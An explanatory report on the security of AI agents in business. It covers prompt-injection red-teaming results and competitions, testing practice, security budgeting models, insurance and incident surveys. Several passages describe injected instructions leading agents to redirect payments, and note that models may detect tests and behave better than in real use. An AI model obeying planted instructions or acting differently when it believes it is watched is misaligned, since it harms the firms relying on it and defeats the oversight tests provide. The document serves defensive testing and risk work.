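CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that the comparison between models is more useful to a buyer than the absolute figures, and that more capable models weren't consistently more robust. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often as attacks on Kimi. A company therefore can't assume that the most capable model on its shortlist is the safest one to handle email from its suppliers.

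### Results in the 2026 system cards

AI laboratories publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it. Anthropic's cards from 2026 show a large improvement in its models' resistance to prompt injection.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Graphical interface | 17.8% on one attempt without safeguards. By the 200th, 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them |
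| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Browser | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Browser | 0% across 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |

The figures for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 come from VentureBeat, and the rest come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But Anthropic found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, and it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports progress for a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, in October.

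The February results are a good reason to test an agent as it will be deployed. The same model resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment but failed most of the time under persistent attack when it operated a computer through the screen. Safeguards made an even larger difference for Opus 4.8. A company that builds its own browser agent on a laboratory's model should check whether those safeguards are included, because without them its risk is closer to the 31.5% than the 0.5%.

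Even if an agent has no failures in 129 scenarios, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming the scenarios are a fair sample of the tasks it will meet. Rehberger's attack on auto mode showed that they may not be.

Laboratories don't all test the same things. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to other services. By July, OpenAI had acknowledged in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which could therefore no longer tell good models from better ones. Harder tests are appearing, including *FrontierBreach* from the security company PromptArmor, which uses long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor presents it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's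 Gemini 4 Carbon.

### How often, by whom, and what should block a launch

Few of the frameworks compared earlier call for repeated test attacks, and they are fairly vague about schedules. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing agents in an isolated environment before deployment, evaluating their capabilities throughout development, and having outsiders regularly review systems with high privileges. They also recommend varying the test conditions, for example by changing the agent's autonomy or adding other agents.

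The frameworks give even less guidance on which test results should stop a launch. The Five Eyes agencies say evaluation should inform decisions to expand or withdraw an agent's access, but they set no maximum attack success rate. The Cloud Security Alliance comes closest to a hard rule by requiring adversarial testing before an agent can reach the highest level of autonomy.

A single maximum failure rate for all agents would be hard to defend, because 2% is trivial for misfiled notes but alarming for payments. A company can instead set limits according to the consequences of each failure. For the procurement agent, any successful payment to an unapproved account could block the release until engineers fix the fault and repeat the test. A leak of one supplier's prices in a small share of attempts could require written acceptance from the head of purchasing. It is best to set these limits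 before the test, because once a launch date is close, people find reasons why a particular failure doesn't count.

### Cost, automated attackers and independence

Attacks are cheap to buy in bulk. The 2025 competition paid $171,800 in prizes, or about $2.80 per successful attack, and the next one paid about $4.60 per successful attack from a $40,000 pool. These figures exclude the organisers' staff costs and the many hours participants worked unpaid.

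Staff account for most of a company's own red-teaming costs. Suppose the team tests the procurement agent on 40 scenarios, runs each one 25 times, and spends 50 cents per run. One round costs $500, and repeating it after each of 30 changes a year costs $15,000. The engineer who studies the failures and repairs them will cost much more. Some tools are free. CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo and published the result, and Dziemian and colleagues released their competition environment.

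Automated attackers are improving. OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, because its existing red-teaming methods couldn't keep up. It trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, and uses it to find weaknesses to fix before wider deployment. A tool like this suits the repetitive parts of red teaming, such as trying 500 versions of a footnote after each model update.

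People still seem better at finding new kinds of attack. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, human participants succeeded in every scenario they attacked, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. In the later competition, each of the four most widely applicable attack templates came from a single person. Both results predate GPT-Red, so the gap may have narrowed, but dropping human testers based on a developer's own account of its tool would be unwise.

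The tester's independence matters because the results depend heavily on which attacks the tester chooses. The team that built the procurement agent will tend to test the dangers it designed for. An outside firm brings fresh ideas but wants to be hired again, and a company that sells protection, as PromptArmor does, gains when models look vulnerable. Gray Swan's competitions depend on sponsorship from the laboratories whose models they test. To limit bias, the organisers hid the models' names from participants. They also give each laboratory the attacks on its own models. This helps the laboratory fix weaknesses, but later scores may partly reflect practice on similar attacks. New scenarios in each round reduce that effect.

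The competition is now held regularly, with five rounds between the start of 2026 and August. Gray Swan has also opened a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents as companies run them, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection, one of the sponsors. Such a bounty tests the model together with the software around it, which most tests leave out because they attack the model in a simplified setting.

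### Does red teaming reduce incidents?

Red teaming can prevent an incident only if somebody repairs the faults it finds. Suppose 60% of the attacks that would otherwise harm a company are of a kind its testers try, the testers find 70% of the faults those attacks would use, and engineers repair 80% of what the testers find. Red teaming then prevents about a third of the harm (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8). If the engineers repair only 20%, it prevents about 8% at almost the same cost. A company can easily measure its repair rate and can plant faults to estimate what share its testers find, but it can only guess what share of harmful attacks are of a kind its testers try.

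Red teaming has probably improved the models. Developers have had several years of attack data to train on, and the system cards show falling attack success rates. Attacks that once worked now mostly fail. However, Anthropic changed much else between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so the drop may have other causes. Lower rates in tests also don't establish that companies have fewer incidents, and none of the competitions or system cards compares incident rates at companies that red-team their agents with rates at companies that don't.

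Red teaming can test only the attacks that someone has imagined. This is a serious objection, and Rehberger's file trick is a good example of it. One reply is that attackers reuse ideas. If a single template works in half the scenarios of a competition, a repair that defeats it protects against many attacks that nobody has written yet. The better reply is that a test can prompt a repair much broader than the attack that exposed the fault. Unlike training the model to ignore the footnote in the quotation, blocking all changes to bank details also stops attacks through channels the testers never considered.

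A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of this, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. This could make red-team results too optimistic, since an agent that notices a bank is fake may become suspicious of everything it reads there. Results could also be too pessimistic if a model takes a risk because it thinks nothing is real.

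Realistic scenarios reduce the risk that an agent detects a test and behaves differently, but they may not remove it. Dziemian and colleagues based their coding scenarios on real work sessions and found that attacks succeeded less often there than in other settings. They suggest that these scenarios may resemble the material developers use for safety training, in which case even a realistic test can overstate a model's security. Controls outside the model are easier to test reliably because a payment cap, for example, works the same way whether or not the agent detects a test.

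To test the model itself, the company can occasionally plant a harmless instruction in the real mailbox, such as a request to email an address the company owns. If the agent obeys more often there than in the test environment, the test results are too optimistic.

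## Deciding what to spend on first

Red teaming usually finds more faults than a company can fix at once, and fixing them draws on the same budget as other controls. To set priorities, the company can estimate how much loss each control would prevent in a year and compare that with the control's cost.

### Expected losses and the return on a control

Annualised loss expectancy is the expected yearly loss from one kind of incident:

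*annualised loss expectancy = incidents per year × average loss per incident*

Return on security investment compares the loss a control prevents with what it costs:

*return = (yearly loss prevented − yearly cost) ÷ yearly cost*

Suppose the company makes these estimates for the procurement agent. All the figures are invented.

| Incident | Incidents per year | Average loss | Annualised loss expectancy |
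|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a fraudster | 0.5 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Leak of suppliers' prices | 0.2 | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| Wrong part or quantity ordered | 4 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

The company is considering three controls. A payee check blocks payments to new or changed bank accounts until a buyer has phoned the supplier, and stops 80% of the fraudulent payments. An injection filter, a specialised AI product, stops 60% of the fraudulent payments and half of the leaks. Those figures are generous for a filter facing attackers who reword their text. An order check compares each order with earlier ones and stops 60% of the ordering mistakes.

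| Control | Yearly cost | Loss prevented alone | Return alone | Loss prevented once the payee check is in place | Return once the payee check is in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payee check | $15,000 | $80,000 | 433% | | |
| Injection filter | $30,000 | $90,000 | 200% | $42,000 | 40% |
| Order check | $10,000 | $24,000 | 140% | $24,000 | 140% |

After the payee check, the order check is the better second purchase, because the payee check leaves only $20,000 of expected fraud for the filter to reduce. The filter ranks second when each control is judged separately. Using the 40% figure here assumes that the filter stops the same share of the remaining frauds as of all frauds. If it catches only frauds that the payee check would have stopped anyway, its only added benefit is preventing $30,000 of leaks, which equals its cost.

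Ignoring the overlap between controls can produce impossible totals. Counted separately, the payee check and the filter seem to prevent $170,000 of losses, but fraud and leaks together cost only $160,000. Recalculating after each purchase is safer. All three controls are still worth buying here, because together they prevent $146,000 of losses for $55,000.

A company also needs to redo the calculation when its agent handles more cases. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot* (2026) gives a formula for sampled human review, in which the share of errors caught falls once there are more cases than reviewers can handle. Suppose a buyer can check 20 purchases a day and spots 60% of the bad ones among those checked. Review then stops 60% of bad purchases when the agent makes 20 a day, but only 15% when it makes 80. In the paper's example, the planned expansion would require controls that contain about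 75% of the expected loss, but sampled review contains only about 31%.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

Methods like these can show whether a control is worth its cost, but they hardly help a company find the best total to spend, as Willemson points out in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*. Gordon and Loeb (2002) proposed a model for that total in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*.

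Their model covers one set of information, such as a customer list, and one threat. The vulnerability, *v*, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. *L* is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attacks, so a 50% chance of an attack that would cost $4 million if it succeeded gives an *L* of $2 million. Without further spending, the expected loss is *vL*.

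Spending an amount *z* lowers the probability of a successful attack from *v* to *S(z, v)*. Each dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before, and no finite sum brings it to zero. The firm chooses the *z* that maximises its net benefit:

*[v − S(z, v)]L − z*

At the best amount, the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb solved this for two classes of *S*, in which *a* and *b* measure how productive the spending is:

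*S = v/(az + 1)^b* and *S = v^(az + 1)*

In both classes, the best amount to spend never exceeds *vL/e*, or about 37% of the expected loss (*e* is about 2.718). It is often much lower. In the first class with *b* = 1, for instance, it never exceeds 25% of that loss.

Suppose *v* is 0.4, *L* is $2 million, *b* is 1 and *a* is 0.00001 per dollar. The expected loss is $800,000, and the best spending is:

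*z = (√(avL) − 1)/a = (√8 − 1)/0.00001 ≈ $183,000*

| Spending | Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| $100,000 | 20% | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| $183,000 (best) | 14.1% | $283,000 | $466,000 |
| $294,000 (37% ceiling) | 10.2% | $203,000 | $497,000 |
| $400,000 | 8% | $160,000 | $560,000 |

A company that mistook the ceiling for a target would overspend by $111,000 and end up $31,000 worse off. The total changes fairly little for budgets between $100,000 and $294,000, so a moderate budgeting error isn't expensive. An error in *a* matters far more. If each dollar is a tenth as effective as assumed, the best budget is zero. If each dollar is ten times as effective, the best budget is about $79,000, because a small budget already achieves most of the possible reduction in risk.

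Gordon and Loeb also found that it isn't always best to spend the most on the most vulnerable information. In their second class, with *a* at 0.00001 and *L* at $400,000, spending pays only when the vulnerability is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Above that range, protection costs more than it saves.

This result needs care when applied to agents because the model assumes that the cost of a successful attack is fixed. A company can often lower that cost for very little money by capping the payments an agent can make or removing one of its permissions. Such restrictions may be worthwhile even when the agent is too exposed to justify spending on its defense.

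### Exceptions to the 37% rule

Gordon and Loeb left open whether their ceiling applied to every *S* that met their conditions. Willemson's 2006 paper, *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. He began with a function in which a large enough budget removes the vulnerability completely, then adjusted it to fit the original conditions. With the adjusted function, optimal spending could approach 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped the condition that the second derivative of *S* be continuous, optimal spending could approach 100%.

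These cases arise when returns diminish slowly. Suppose a company is replacing shared keys one at a time, and each replacement removes about the same amount of risk. If the first replacement is worth its cost, nearly every later one is too, even when replacing all the keys costs almost as much as the expected loss.

Mathematicians have since extended the 37% result to a large range of functions, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, an article on applying the model, but the result can still fail outside that range. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that start-up costs can also push the best level of spending above 37% of the expected loss. If the company in the example had to build a $150,000 gateway before any other spending could work, its best total would be about $333,000, or 42% of the expected loss, and it would still save money overall.

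Darapaneni and colleagues are therefore too strict when they apply the model to agents and advise spending no more than a third of the expected harm on controlling what agents do. More usefully, they point out that an organisation can't estimate that harm if it can't reconstruct what its agents did, which is a reason to pay for good logs early. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) adapts the model to attacks that come in bursts, which seems realistic for agents because one attack template can work on many of them.

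*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) makes a larger change by letting the firm choose how widely to deploy AI as well as how much to spend on security. More capable AI is more productive, but companies often give it wider access, which makes a breach more costly. Choi finds that when potential losses are high, an improvement in AI can make it sensible for a firm to deploy less of it.

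If the firm always chooses its best security budget, and that budget is above zero, Choi's profit formula gives:

*best deployment = capability + readiness + 1 − 2√(loss factor × capability)*

Readiness here means how well the firm has organised its work to benefit from AI. With readiness at 5 and the loss factor at 4, doubling capability from 1 to 2 reduces the best level of deployment from 3 to about 2.3. With the loss factor at 1, the same improvement raises it from 5 to about 5.2. The units are arbitrary, but the comparison implies that a company that first limits what a breach can damage has more to gain from a better model. Choi assumes that access widens as capability grows, so the result doesn't apply to a company that upgrades an agent's model and leaves its permissions unchanged.

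### The order that the frameworks imply

None of this arithmetic appears in the main frameworks, but some of them list controls that a company should have before others.

| Source | First | Later | Inventory of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance, Appendix A | Strong authentication, least privilege, expiring credentials, sandboxing, threat modelling, tested incident plans | No ranking within the list | Not listed |
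| Anthropic's guide, as summarised by Pomerium | Cryptographic identities, short-lived tokens, access denied by default, logs, simple filters | Sandboxes for each agent, tamper-proof logs, then AI classifiers | Not listed in the lowest tier |
| CyberRisk Alliance toolkit | Governance team, inventory, risk tiers, use policy | Logging, identity and access standards, then monitoring | Days 1–30 |
| Forrester's AEGIS | Governance and automated policy rules | Identity and data security, then secure development, then zero trust | No separate step |

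The list from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is nearly all ordinary security work and includes no specialised AI products.

The lowest tier of Anthropic's guide is similar. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) reports that static keys no longer meet even that tier's requirements, and that identity comes first because access limits and audit trails depend on it. Pomerium sells access software, so this order suits it, but the Five Eyes agencies, which have no such product to sell, list much the same controls. The guide also recommends that companies, before spending more on detection, measure how long anomalies go unnoticed and what share of alerts staff investigate. If staff investigate only a third of their alerts, another detector will mostly add to the backlog.

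CyberRisk Alliance's *Agentic AI Executive Reporting Toolkit* (2026) is the only one of the three that puts an inventory in the first month. More than 30 security chiefs developed it in weekly meetings, according to *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* (Damore, 2026), an article on the Alliance's own news site. The toolkit's 90-day plan starts controlled pilots in the same month as logging and access standards. A company should finish the standards for each agent before piloting it.

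All three sources therefore put access controls ahead of specialised AI products, but only the toolkit starts with an inventory. Starting there makes sense because a company can't limit the permissions of an agent it doesn't know about, and compiling a list is cheap. Access controls should come next, because a filter on incoming email does nothing against someone who has stolen the agent's key. These arguments rest on which controls depend on which, and none of the three sources compares the losses that different orders would prevent.

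Forrester's *The AEGIS Framework* schedules identity work to start after three months, and limits on agents' decisions and connections to start after a year. That may suit a company still planning its first agents. A company with working agents should introduce these limits earlier, because a procurement agent that went live in month four could otherwise run for eight months without them.

### Budgets and insurance

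Spending on agent security is hard to separate from a company's other security spending, because the identity systems and logs that protect agents usually protect employees and ordinary software too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how much was spent on protecting it. CyberRisk Alliance, in its toolkit, tells security chiefs to prepare an investment roadmap for the board but suggests no amounts.

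Companies can also pay an insurer to take on some of the risk. Trout and colleagues say that most agent risk currently falls under "silent coverage", meaning cyber and liability policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. The insurer hasn't charged for the risk, and the customer may find out only after a loss whether the policy pays. Some insurers have started to add AI exclusions. A company with a procurement agent should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers a payment the agent makes on a fraudster's instructions.

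Insurers may be underestimating the risk. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported a mature governance model for autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups and used different questions, so the gap is only suggestive evidence that insurers are too optimistic.

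Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula, which they describe as schematic:

*premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)*

Estimates of severity would come from past incidents and red teaming, and estimates of probability from tests of how often the agent fails in normal use. Exposure would ideally reflect how much the company uses AI, not just its revenue. The system factor would lower the premium for agents with stronger safeguards, so one protected by CaMeL could cost less to insure than one with a filter. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for faults that could affect many customers at once.

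The procurement agent's expected loss before controls was $200,000 a year. With an accumulation loading of 1.2, a profit margin of 10% and the other two factors at 1, the premium would be about $267,000. The three controls reduce the expected loss to $54,000, and the premium to $72,000 if the insurer gives full credit for them. In both cases the premium exceeds the expected loss, so it makes little sense to insure routine ordering mistakes. Insurance is more useful for a loss the company couldn't absorb, which Gordon and Loeb excluded from their model.

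Even then, insurance may cover only part of a loss. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurance pays only 28% of the losses in the average breach at companies that have it. They also advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures in the underlying AI model, because three developers supply over 80% of the business market and one defect could lead to claims from many companies at once. This exclusion would be hard to apply. If the procurement agent orders 4,000 valves instead of 400, the cause might be a model error, which the policy would exclude, or a badly written prompt, which it might cover. Without detailed logs, neither the insurer nor the company could prove which it was.

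Trout works for an AI insurance company, and the co-authors include staff of the insurer QBE and the broker Aon. They forecast that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry cooperates. They would profit from that market, so the forecast is better read as a plan. Their account of silent coverage is more credible because it reflects badly on their own industry.

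### Sparse data and very large losses

A serious objection to all these calculations is that nobody knows the inputs. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, says that systematic claim histories for agents don't yet exist. Gordon and Loeb conceded that there is no simple way to find the probabilities used in their model. There is also little evidence for any particular form of *S*. Willemson describes one Japanese study of email viruses that favoured Gordon and Loeb's second class over their first, but the study didn't test other forms.

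IBM's published average of $4.88 million for a data breach in 2024, which Choi cites, is of little use for estimating what a procurement agent with a $10,000 payment limit could lose. The figure covers data breaches in general, and it comes from a company that sells security services.

Rare, very large losses make the problem worse. Suppose 99 out of 100 leaks cost $20,000 and the other costs $20 million. The true average is about $220,000. A company that has had ten leaks has about a 90% chance of never having had a $20 million one. In that case, it would estimate the average at $20,000, which is too low by a factor of 11, and it could not detect the error from its own records.

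Past data also go out of date quickly. An index from Trout's company suggests that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over that period. But the largest losses appear to be growing. Trout and colleagues contrast a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 with a 2025 lawsuit over false statements in Google's AI search results. In the Google case, a solar company's lost contracts ran to tens of millions of dollars. They warn that the index data are too noisy for strong conclusions, but an average from 2024 could still overstate or understate current risk.

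A company often needs only a rough range to decide. The payee check costs $15,000 and stops 80% of fraudulent payments, so it pays for itself if expected fraud exceeds $18,750 a year. The $100,000 estimate could be five times too high and the check would still be worth buying. The order check breaks even at about $16,700 of mistakes a year, which the company can compare with its purchasing records.

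Once the payee check is in place, the filter is worth buying only if expected losses from leaks exceed $36,000 a year. If the company thinks the figure could be anywhere between $10,000 and $600,000, it can't tell whether to buy the filter, so it should work on estimating the cost of a leak rather than refining the other figures. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* similarly uses invented loss scenarios to test whether its conclusions hold under different assumptions, not to set final insurance rates.

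Ranges don't fully solve the problem of rare, very large losses, because a ranking based on ordinary incidents will undervalue a control that matters only in a disaster. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot* sensibly uses the expected-loss calculation alongside a qualitative risk rating and never lets the calculation override a veto or a mandatory control. A company can also reduce the largest losses. If the finance system limits the procurement agent to $50,000 of payments a day and someone reviews them every morning, direct payment losses can't go far beyond $50,000 before a person has a chance to notice. The limit also makes the average loss from fraud much easier to estimate. A leak can't be capped this way, because a single email can contain every supplier's prices.

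## Evidence on which elements reduce incidents

To calculate the return on a payee check, a company needs to know what share of fraudulent payments the check would stop. The best evidence would come from comparing companies that use such a check with similar companies that don't. Ordinary cybersecurity has some evidence of this kind, but many of the published figures for AI agents come from surveys that security vendors ran or paid for.

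### What good evidence would look like

A study of whether a control works needs every company in it to count the same events. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), there is no standard for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. If one company logged every email its software refused to send and another logged only confirmed leaks, the first would look more dangerous even if it were safer.

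The study also needs the number of agents at risk, because a company with 200 agents has more chances of an incident than one with two. It also has to compare organisations that are otherwise alike, which is easiest when those that get the control first are chosen at random. For example, a software vendor with 870 customers could switch on narrower agent permissions for a random half of them in January and for the rest a year later. If 10% of customers normally have a serious incident in a year and the narrower permissions halve that, a trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while a trial with 200 customers would probably miss it.

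Near misses are more common than serious incidents, so trials that measure them can be smaller. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging failures that someone catches before they take effect, and getting audit data directly from the organisations that run the systems. Aviation has long had confidential reporting of near misses. However, agents behind an enforcement point could seem to have more near misses, because the enforcement point logs the harmful requests it refuses, while an unprotected agent may carry out the same actions without leaving a record. A trial would therefore have to record harmful attempts in the same way for both groups and compare how many succeeded.

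### Surveys disagree about how common incidents are

Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, reports that 88% of firms had experienced or suspected an agent-related incident. For AI-related incidents in general, the figure is 59% in *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) by Teleport, which sells identity and access products. The Cloud Security Alliance has published two figures, 65% and 47%. The 65% figure comes from *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), a survey that the vendor Token Security commissioned. The lowest figure comes from NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), in which one in five organisations reported a breach.

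| Survey | What respondents reported | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | Experienced or suspected a security or privacy incident related to agents | 12 months | 88% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, with Token Security | Agent-related incident | 12 months | 65% |
| Teleport | Confirmed or suspected AI-related incident | Not stated | 59% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Security incident involving an agent | 12 months | 47% |
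| Teleport | Confirmed AI-related incident | Not stated | 35% |
| NeuralTrust | At least one agent-related breach | Not stated | 20% |

Much of the spread comes from what each survey counts as an incident. Of Teleport's 59%, 24 points are incidents that respondents suspected but couldn't prove. If Gravitee's 88% divided in the same proportion, only about 52% of its respondents would have had a confirmed incident. Gravitee also counts privacy incidents, while NeuralTrust counts breaches, a narrower category. InfoQ's *Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise in Security Incidents* cites a Lumos survey with a broad definition, in which 96% of organisations had an identity-related incident in the past year, whether or not AI played a part.

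The surveys also asked different people. Gravitee surveyed 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents, and Teleport surveyed 205 people who run infrastructure security. NeuralTrust surveyed just over 160 security leaders, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* (2025). Only 72% of NeuralTrust's organisations had implemented or were scaling agents. If all the breaches happened at those organisations, their breach rate was about 28%, compared with 20% across the whole sample.

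Gravitee estimates that large American and British firms have 3 million agents, and warns that 1.5 million of them are at risk of "going rogue". Those 1.5 million are the agents that nobody actively monitors or secures. The 88% figure is a share of firms, so it doesn't show how many agents caused an incident.

Teleport's 35% is the best starting estimate for a company, because those respondents had at least confirmed something. But it can't be used to calculate an annualised loss, because Teleport doesn't state the period the figure covers.

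### Teleport's survey in detail

Teleport's survey is the most useful of these because it compares companies that differ in a particular control. In December 2025, Eleven Market Research telephoned the 205 security leaders, who worked at organisations with 500 to more than 10,000 employees in seven industries. Teleport grouped them in several ways and compared how many in each group had an incident.

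| What Teleport compared | Higher incident rate | Lower incident rate | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access given to AI | More than it needs: 76% | Least privilege: 17% | 4.5 |
| Confidence in the company's AI deployment | Confident: 72% | Neutral or not confident: 33% | 2.2 |
| Use of static credentials | High: 67% | Low: 47% | 1.4 |

The risk ratio is the higher rate divided by the lower one. Teleport's report doesn't give the exact questions, its definition of an incident or the size of any group. Group size matters because 17% of 200 companies would be much stronger evidence than 17% of a dozen.

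The overall rate of 59% can be an average of 76% and 17% only if about 71% of the companies were in the over-privileged group. Separately, 70% of respondents said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get. Teleport probably used that answer to form the groups, which would make them about 144 and 61 companies. The 17% would then be 10 or 11 companies. The 76% probably includes suspected incidents, because the group sizes wouldn't match if only confirmed incidents (35%) were counted.

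If this reconstruction is right, the survey doesn't quite measure least privilege. An agent that compares 400 contracts may need more access than any one buyer, and an agent with a buyer's access may still have far more than its task requires. The low rate also depends on few companies. If five more of the 61 had incidents they never noticed, the group's rate would rise to 25% and the risk ratio would fall to 3.

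Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. With groups of 144 and 61, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio is about 2.5 to 7.8. For static credentials, a similar reconstruction gives a difference of 6 to 34 percentage points, so the benefit of avoiding them could be small.

The Teleport survey measured the share of companies with at least one incident, so a company with 30 incidents counts the same as a company with one. Teleport nevertheless told the press that companies with excessive permissions have "4.5x more security incidents", and InfoQ repeated the claim.

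The confidence result is a reason to doubt that these gaps show cause and effect, since a company is unlikely to prevent incidents by becoming less confident. Teleport says only that confidence isn't the same as safety. It is similarly careful about financial services, where 84% of companies reported or suspected an incident. Teleport thinks these companies are probably further ahead with AI, not inherently less secure. Companies that are further ahead may also have given their AI more access, which would explain part of the 76%. But Teleport is less cautious about access and recommends least privilege as the "highest-ROI intervention", although the survey didn't measure what any control costs.

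### Could something else explain 76% against 17%?

A confounder is a trait that makes a company more likely both to give AI too much access and to have incidents. The E-value measures how strong a confounder would have to be to produce the whole gap by itself. For a risk ratio *RR*, the formula is:

*E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))*

Teleport's ratio of 4.47 gives 4.47 + √(4.47 × 3.47), or about 8.4. If access made no difference and heavy use of AI caused all the extra incidents, two ratios would have to be about 8.4 to reproduce Teleport's figures. Heavy users would need an incident rate of 76%, compared with 9% for light users, and every over-privileged company would have to be a heavy user, compared with 12% of the others. Either ratio could be smaller if the other were larger, but neither could be below 4.5.

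The traits that Teleport reports are much weaker than that. Incident rates range from 84% in financial services to 36% in the industry with the lowest rate, a ratio of 2.3, and the ratio for confidence is 2.2. Neither trait could explain the gap alone, though several such traits together might. By the same test, a confounder with ratios of only 2.2 could explain away the result for static credentials.

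The number of agents is a more plausible explanation. If each agent has a 2% chance of causing an incident in a year, a company with nine agents has a 17% chance of at least one incident, and a company with 70 agents has a 76% chance. These percentages match Teleport's two figures, even though every agent in the example is equally safe. The over-privileged companies would need to average nearly eight times as many agents as the others, which is a large difference between averages. But agent numbers could easily vary that much between a company with 500 employees and one with more than 10,000. Teleport doesn't report how many agents the companies have.

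The E-value also doesn't account for errors other than confounding. An incident can change how people answer the question about access. For example, a company whose agent deleted a database might investigate and conclude that the agent had too much access, while another company with identical permissions and no incident calls its access appropriate. This difference in reporting would exaggerate the benefit of least privilege. Reverse causation could also hide some of the benefit, if companies tightened access after an incident and then reported both the incident and the tight access.

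Teleport, which sells products that limit access, also chose the questions and gave the most prominence to the comparison with the largest gap. That doesn't make the answers false, but a large gap is easier to find when you can try several comparisons.

Least privilege is still likely to reduce incidents somewhat, mainly because an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. The size of the reduction is unclear, so the 4.5 figure shouldn't go into a budget calculation. A stronger survey would record each agent's permissions from the company's own systems and then count incidents over the following year.

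### What the breach reports add

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) announced the latest edition of an annual study of breach costs. "AI-enabled" means that attackers used AI, mostly for deepfakes and malicious software. Separately, more than 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted their own AI models or applications. The law firm Alston & Bird puts the figure at 21%, up from 13% a year earlier.

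All 602 organisations in the study had suffered a breach, so the 21% isn't an incident rate for companies in general. The increase may partly reflect wider use of AI, and the category covers more than agents. The most common causes were weaknesses in surrounding systems, namely compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%).

IBM's most quoted result is that 92% of the organisations whose AI was attacked lacked proper controls on access to it. IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) put the figure at 97%. Such a figure alone is weak evidence that access controls reduce incidents, because nearly all the organisations that were not attacked might lack them too. Cybersecurity Dive reports that only four in ten organisations limited access to their AI systems, which provides part of the missing comparison. If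 that refers to the same 602 organisations, about 4% of those that limited access had a breach of their AI, compared with 32% of the rest.

The result agrees with Teleport's but has similar faults. IBM's two figures may come from differently worded questions, and a company whose AI has just been attacked is unlikely to describe its access controls as proper. The comparison also leaves out every company whose controls helped it avoid a breach.

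IBM provides less evidence on ownership. Unapproved AI was involved in 43% of security incidents, more than double the previous year's share, and 68% of the breached organisations had no policy for overseeing AI or limiting its unapproved use. Without the same percentage for companies that had no breach, nobody can tell whether such a policy helps.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* uses cases contributed by investigators, police and insurers rather than a survey. It covers more than 31,000 incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches. Verizon defines an incident as an event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset, and a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data. Under these definitions, an agent that deleted a database would cause an incident but not a breach, and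 an agent that ordered 4,000 valves instead of 400 might cause neither.

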